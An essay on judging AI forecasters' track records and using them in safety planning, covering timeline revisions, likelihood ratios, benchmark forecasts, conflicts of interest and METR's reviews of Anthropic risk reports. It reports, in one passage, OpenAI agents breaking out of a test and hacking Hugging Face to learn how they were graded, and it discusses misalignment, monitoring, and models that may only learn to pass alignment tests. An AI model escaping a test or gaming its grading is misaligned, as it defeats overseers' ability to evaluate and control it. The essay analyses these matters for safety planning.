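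AI Futures Project's revisions this year varied in size. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for replacing programmers forward from late 2029. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in August but were somewhat more confident in them. Three months later, their dates changed a great deal because of one new estimate from METR.

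#### Who agrees and who doesn't

Dwarkesh Patel announced that he had changed his mind three days after the group's update. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take at least most of a decade. He now expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because it advanced so quickly in mathematics. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause.

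Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but not the conclusion that others drew from it. He argues that METR measured how fast AI is automating AI research, which doesn't show whether automated researchers could quickly produce AI that beats experts in other fields. The automated researchers might have to wait for data from those fields, for example. He also thinks that more computation for experiments probably caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI caused less of it.

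Ege Erdil, who worked with Besiroglu on the corrected Chinchilla formula, expects AGI to take longer. In a debate that Patel published on 27 November, he gave a median of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. He has been too cautious before about AI revenue. In an earlier exchange with Kokotajlo and Cotra, he suggested that individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten years. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had already reached that rate by the end of 2025.

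In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert on a wider panel gave a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would be "rapid", with AI outperforming any software engineer and independently developing cures for cancer, and a 28% chance that it would be "slow". But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) points out that the survey had asked what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would have answered 25% for rapid. The published figures may therefore partly be predictions of other panel members' opinions.

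The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 can be checked long before Erdil's for 2040. Even in 2027 the result may be unclear, because no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers just to show that its AI could replace them.

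## How much a track record should count in safety planning

Safety planners have to act before anyone knows whose predicted dates for AGI were right, so for now they can judge forecasters only by how they did on smaller questions. A correct prediction favours one view over another only if the other view made the result less likely. For example, supporters and critics of scaling could both have expected coding assistants to improve after 2022, so the improvement is no reason to trust one side over the other.

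The likelihood ratio measures how far a result should shift a planner's trust between two views, A and B:

new odds = old odds × (chance A gave the result / chance B gave the result)

Suppose a planner starts out thinking A and B are equally likely to be the better guide, and A gave the result a 40% chance while B gave it 10%. A's probability was four times B's, so the odds become 4 to 1 in favor of A, or an 80% chance that A is the better guide.

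### Four surprises or one

The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament provide real numbers.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

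If the four results were independent, a planner could multiply the ratios to get about 65. A planner who started with even odds would then be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide to AI.

At the other extreme, all four results could reflect a single surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Anyone who knew that would learn nothing more from the separate scores, so the planner could count only one ratio, between 2.2 and 3.7, and would be 68% to 79% sure.

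The four results are probably much closer to a single surprise, because a better language model tends to do better on all four tests. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in five later benchmarks, where scores were strongly correlated, perhaps because they all measure one underlying ability. Each result does add a little evidence of its own, since a model could have improved at reading without learning to write proofs, but a ratio of 65 is far too high.

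The AI results also don't show that experts in general deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that experts overestimated progress on climate technology by more than superforecasters did. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both fields, but were closer to the truth only about AI.

Accuracy on benchmarks is also weak evidence about extinction risk, since short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk. Similarly, in the survey of 2025 forecasts that Epoch AI analysed, people who expected human-level machines earlier were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Epoch AI suggests one reason is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about whether such scores bring AGI closer, as Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil do. If both gave a score the same probability, the likelihood ratio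 is 1, so that score doesn't favour either person's view.

### Which records people hear about

Planners often hear of a forecast because it was bold and seems to have come true. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, an imagined history of the following five years. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the years up to 2024. Its yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 partly right and 7 wrong. That is impressive for a story written before ChatGPT, especially since Kokotajlo offered it as one way things might go.

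The share of predictions that were completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions did better than social ones. For instance, Kokotajlo's figure for the largest training run of 2024 was about right, but he wrongly expected excitement about chatbots to fade that year.

The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, already knowing what had happened. The only other forecaster in the comparison was the novelist Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 out of 2 for correctness, compared with Kokotajlo's 1.43, but Asimov was predicting an average of 36 years ahead. To learn how unusual Kokotajlo's score is, someone would have to grade other scenarios from 2021 the same way, including those nobody remembers.

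A complete list of predictions avoids this problem. State of AI Report publishes about ten predictions a year and grades all of them the next year, without editing the original wording. Of the 69 graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Because the report grades its own predictions, the 13 partial results deserve some suspicion. The 48% hit rate is better than it sounds, because many predictions were about unlikely events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing.

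### What people gain from a claim

A company that sells AI has reason to make its models sound capable to customers and safe to regulators. These motives conflict when the company describes how much AI speeds up its own research. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the commentator Markus Brinsa compares two versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement may have been true, but it left out how close the estimate was to two.

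Joe Benton similarly writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. Benton was about to join METR, so he had his new employer's outlook as well as inside knowledge.

The likelihood ratio applies to statements too. If a company would call its risk low 95% of the time when that was true and 50% of the time when it was false, the statement has a ratio of only 1.9. If an outside evaluator would say the same thing 90% of the time when it was true and 15% of the time when it was false, the ratio is 6. A planner can therefore learn something from an interested party, but should give less weight to statements that serve that party's interests than to statements that go against them.

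Evaluators can also have ties to AI companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges concludes that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well, but METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

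Critics can also become attached to a position. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are known for arguing that AI is a "normal technology". In September 2026 they reviewed their own record after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they had put too much trust in companies to take basic precautions and had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking.

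They also say many of their distinctive claims held up, including that dangerous behaviour would become visible well before it caused serious harm. The incidents are consistent with that, but someone who expects small incidents to lead to a catastrophe would also have predicted them, so they do little to separate the two views. The admissions of error are more informative, because the authors had nothing obvious to gain from them.

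Investors have money at stake, but their errors aren't always on the side of optimism. State of AI Report is led by an investor, Nathan Benaich, and its predictions about investment have been among its worst, with one hit, one partial result and two misses in the reports from 2018 to 2024. But the report says its worst recent miss was a prediction that investment in humanoid robots would trail off, which was too pessimistic. Four predictions are too few to show a bias either way.

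### What insiders know

Lab staff see unreleased models and internal experiments, so their opinions may deserve more weight than their public record suggests, but outsiders can rarely check how much more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help its competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

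Much of the private evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

Planners can also count a single piece of evidence more than once. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before led the AI Futures Project to bring its AGI dates forward. A planner who counts the estimate and the revised dates as two confirmations makes the same mistake as one who multiplies four linked benchmark results as if they were independent.

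In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that companies should publish more of this evidence, because they don't make standard claims about risk that outsiders could verify or refute. Without such claims, a planner has no record to compare with a company's latest assurance. Even good scores on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, may only show that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

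### Whether forecasts are still too low

Raising every new forecast because those of 2021 and 2022 underestimated AI on MATH and MMLU may not make forecasts much more accurate. Adding ten points would have improved both of those earlier forecasts, but it would have done little for the 2025 forecasts that 421 people made in the survey Epoch AI analysed. Their median was almost exact on two of the seven numerical questions, too low on three and too high on two. On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, it missed by an average of 10.1 points. Adding ten points to each forecast would have reduced the average miss only to 9.8, because the forecasts for computer use and security would have improved while those for software repair and mathematics got worse.

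The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck, because errors in opposite directions probably cancelled out. Forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model were about 30% too low. Forecasters who had just seen that surprise expected too much of the next year, and their forecasts were about 10% too high.

The forecasters had more trouble with questions closer to safety, such as whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the danger from its models.

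| Rating | Median chance of a rise | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computer security, from low to medium | 60% | Rose |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, from medium to high | 30% | Rose |
| Ability to act autonomously, from low to medium | 65% | Rose |
| Persuasion, from medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

Forecasts of the three ratings that can be scored have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. Many forecasters underestimated the chance that a rating would rise because a model gave enough help to someone with basic training, though they rightly doubted that models would devise truly new weapons. Three questions can't establish a pattern, and forecasters had to predict OpenAI's decisions as well as its models' abilities.

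The forecasters were also overconfident about AI companies' revenue. Only 58% of their 80% confidence ranges contained the actual figure. Their ranges for most benchmarks were much better, with 87% containing the true score for software repair.

State of AI Report often erred in the opposite way from the 2022 misses, by predicting events too early. It attributes its misses more to timing than to direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training one model within a year, which also happened later than predicted.

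Saying that a prediction had the right direction but the wrong date is partly an excuse, because people can say that about almost any prediction of progress if they wait long enough. The distinction still matters to planners, who could have prepared well for either event if their work did not depend on the exact year. Errors in both directions are a reason to plan for a wider range of dates rather than to move every date earlier.

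### Planning by dates and by thresholds

A median forecast for AGI is a poor deadline for finishing a safeguard. Even if it is perfectly calibrated, AGI would arrive before the safeguard was ready half the time. The median can also change. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measurements into a model of AI progress, the model's median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. If a safeguard takes three years to build, a plan based on that median would have to start work in 2027 instead of 2040.

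Alternatively, a developer can commit to act when tests show that a model has reached a certain ability. Nobody has to agree on a date for AGI, and the plan speeds up if AI does. It still needs a short-range forecast, because the warning has to come early enough for people to respond:

safety margin = yearly rate of progress × years needed to respond

Suppose a safeguard takes 18 months to build. If models gain 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the rate for models without reasoning training, the alarm should go off 9 points below the dangerous level. At the recent rate of 14 points a year, models would gain those 9 points in less than eight months, so the alarm would have to go off 21 points below the dangerous level.

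Tests can also fail to show when a model crosses a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to measure further progress.

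A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists new ones for the automation of AI research and for the development of new biological and chemical weapons. A change may correct a badly chosen threshold, but it also makes it harder to know whether the company would have stopped at the old one.

Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, said the third version of Anthropic's scaling policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, had abandoned commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that risks were under control. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the changes as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when tests are unreliable, but a risk threshold protects people only if someone is required to act when a model crosses it.

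### Preparing too early or too late

Preparing too early wastes money and effort. Preparing too late can mean having no defence when it is needed, and a loss of control might be irreversible. A planner can compare these costs with a simple rule:

prepare now if chance of needing it × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost

Suppose preparation takes 1 unit of resources, being caught unprepared would lose 100, and preparation would prevent a quarter of that loss. Preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of needing it exceeds 4%. The tournament's forecasts of whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists can stand in for that chance. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. The table shows how two planners would combine these forecasts, depending on how much each learns from the AI results.

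| | Chance before the results | After a ratio of 3 | After a ratio of 65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with equal trust in both groups | 5.0% | 7.0% | 8.9% |
| Starts with 10% trust in the experts | 1.8% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

The planner who trusts both groups equally should prepare in every case, so the forecasting record doesn't affect that planner's decision. The planner who mostly trusts the superforecasters should prepare only if the ratio is 65, but that ratio comes from wrongly treating the four results as independent. That mistake would reverse the second planner's decision.

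The main objection to early work is that much of it may be aimed at the wrong system. Someone who prepared in 2022 for a giant Gato would have planned for one network controlling everything from games to robots. Developers instead built language models that reason at length and use tools. Measurements can also lose their purpose, as happened when OpenAI dropped its persuasion category. If half of early work proves useless, the break-even chance in the example rises from 4% to 8%. The planner with equal trust should then wait unless the results justify a ratio much higher than 3.

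Planners have good reason to choose safety work that would be useful with many kinds of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan, who reject the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic, still want more research on controlling agents, better tools for controlling them, and changes within companies so that staff use those tools. They think methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. People who expect AGI in 2027 and people who expect it decades later can both support such work, so planners don't have to decide first which group has the better record.

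### When safety depends on what a model can't do

A company can argue that a model is safe because it has good aims, because safeguards would stop it, or because it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly for the last reason, that its models had limited abilities. They found Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", meaning aims that conflict with what the developers intended. They also weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

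The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. METR thought examples missing from the public version made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument has roughly this form, with each chance assuming the earlier steps have happened:

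chance of catastrophe = chance the model tries × chance it is able × chance safeguards fail

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of trying to cause harm, a 1% chance of being able to, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. Multiplying these gives a 0.05% chance of harm, which is low even though the model might well try and the safeguards would fail half the time. If a later model has a 40% chance of being able to cause harm, and its aims and the safeguards stay the same, the result rises to 2%, forty times as high.

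METR (2026) had reasoned similarly in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed because evidence outside Anthropic's report showed that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do such research in key fields. It would probably have disagreed based only on the report, which relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

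By June, a newer model's abilities were harder to bound. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. It based this on seeing the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and on some private information from Anthropic.

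Claims that AI can't do something have often been wrong when people extended them to future systems, as LeCun did with his pushed-table example. METR's claim deserves more trust because it was narrower and covered models METR could examine, but that trust shouldn't extend to the next model. Anthropic's August report covered models as of 15 July, and METR's review of the misalignment section appeared 97 days later. If the best models gained 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would have gained nearly four points in that time.
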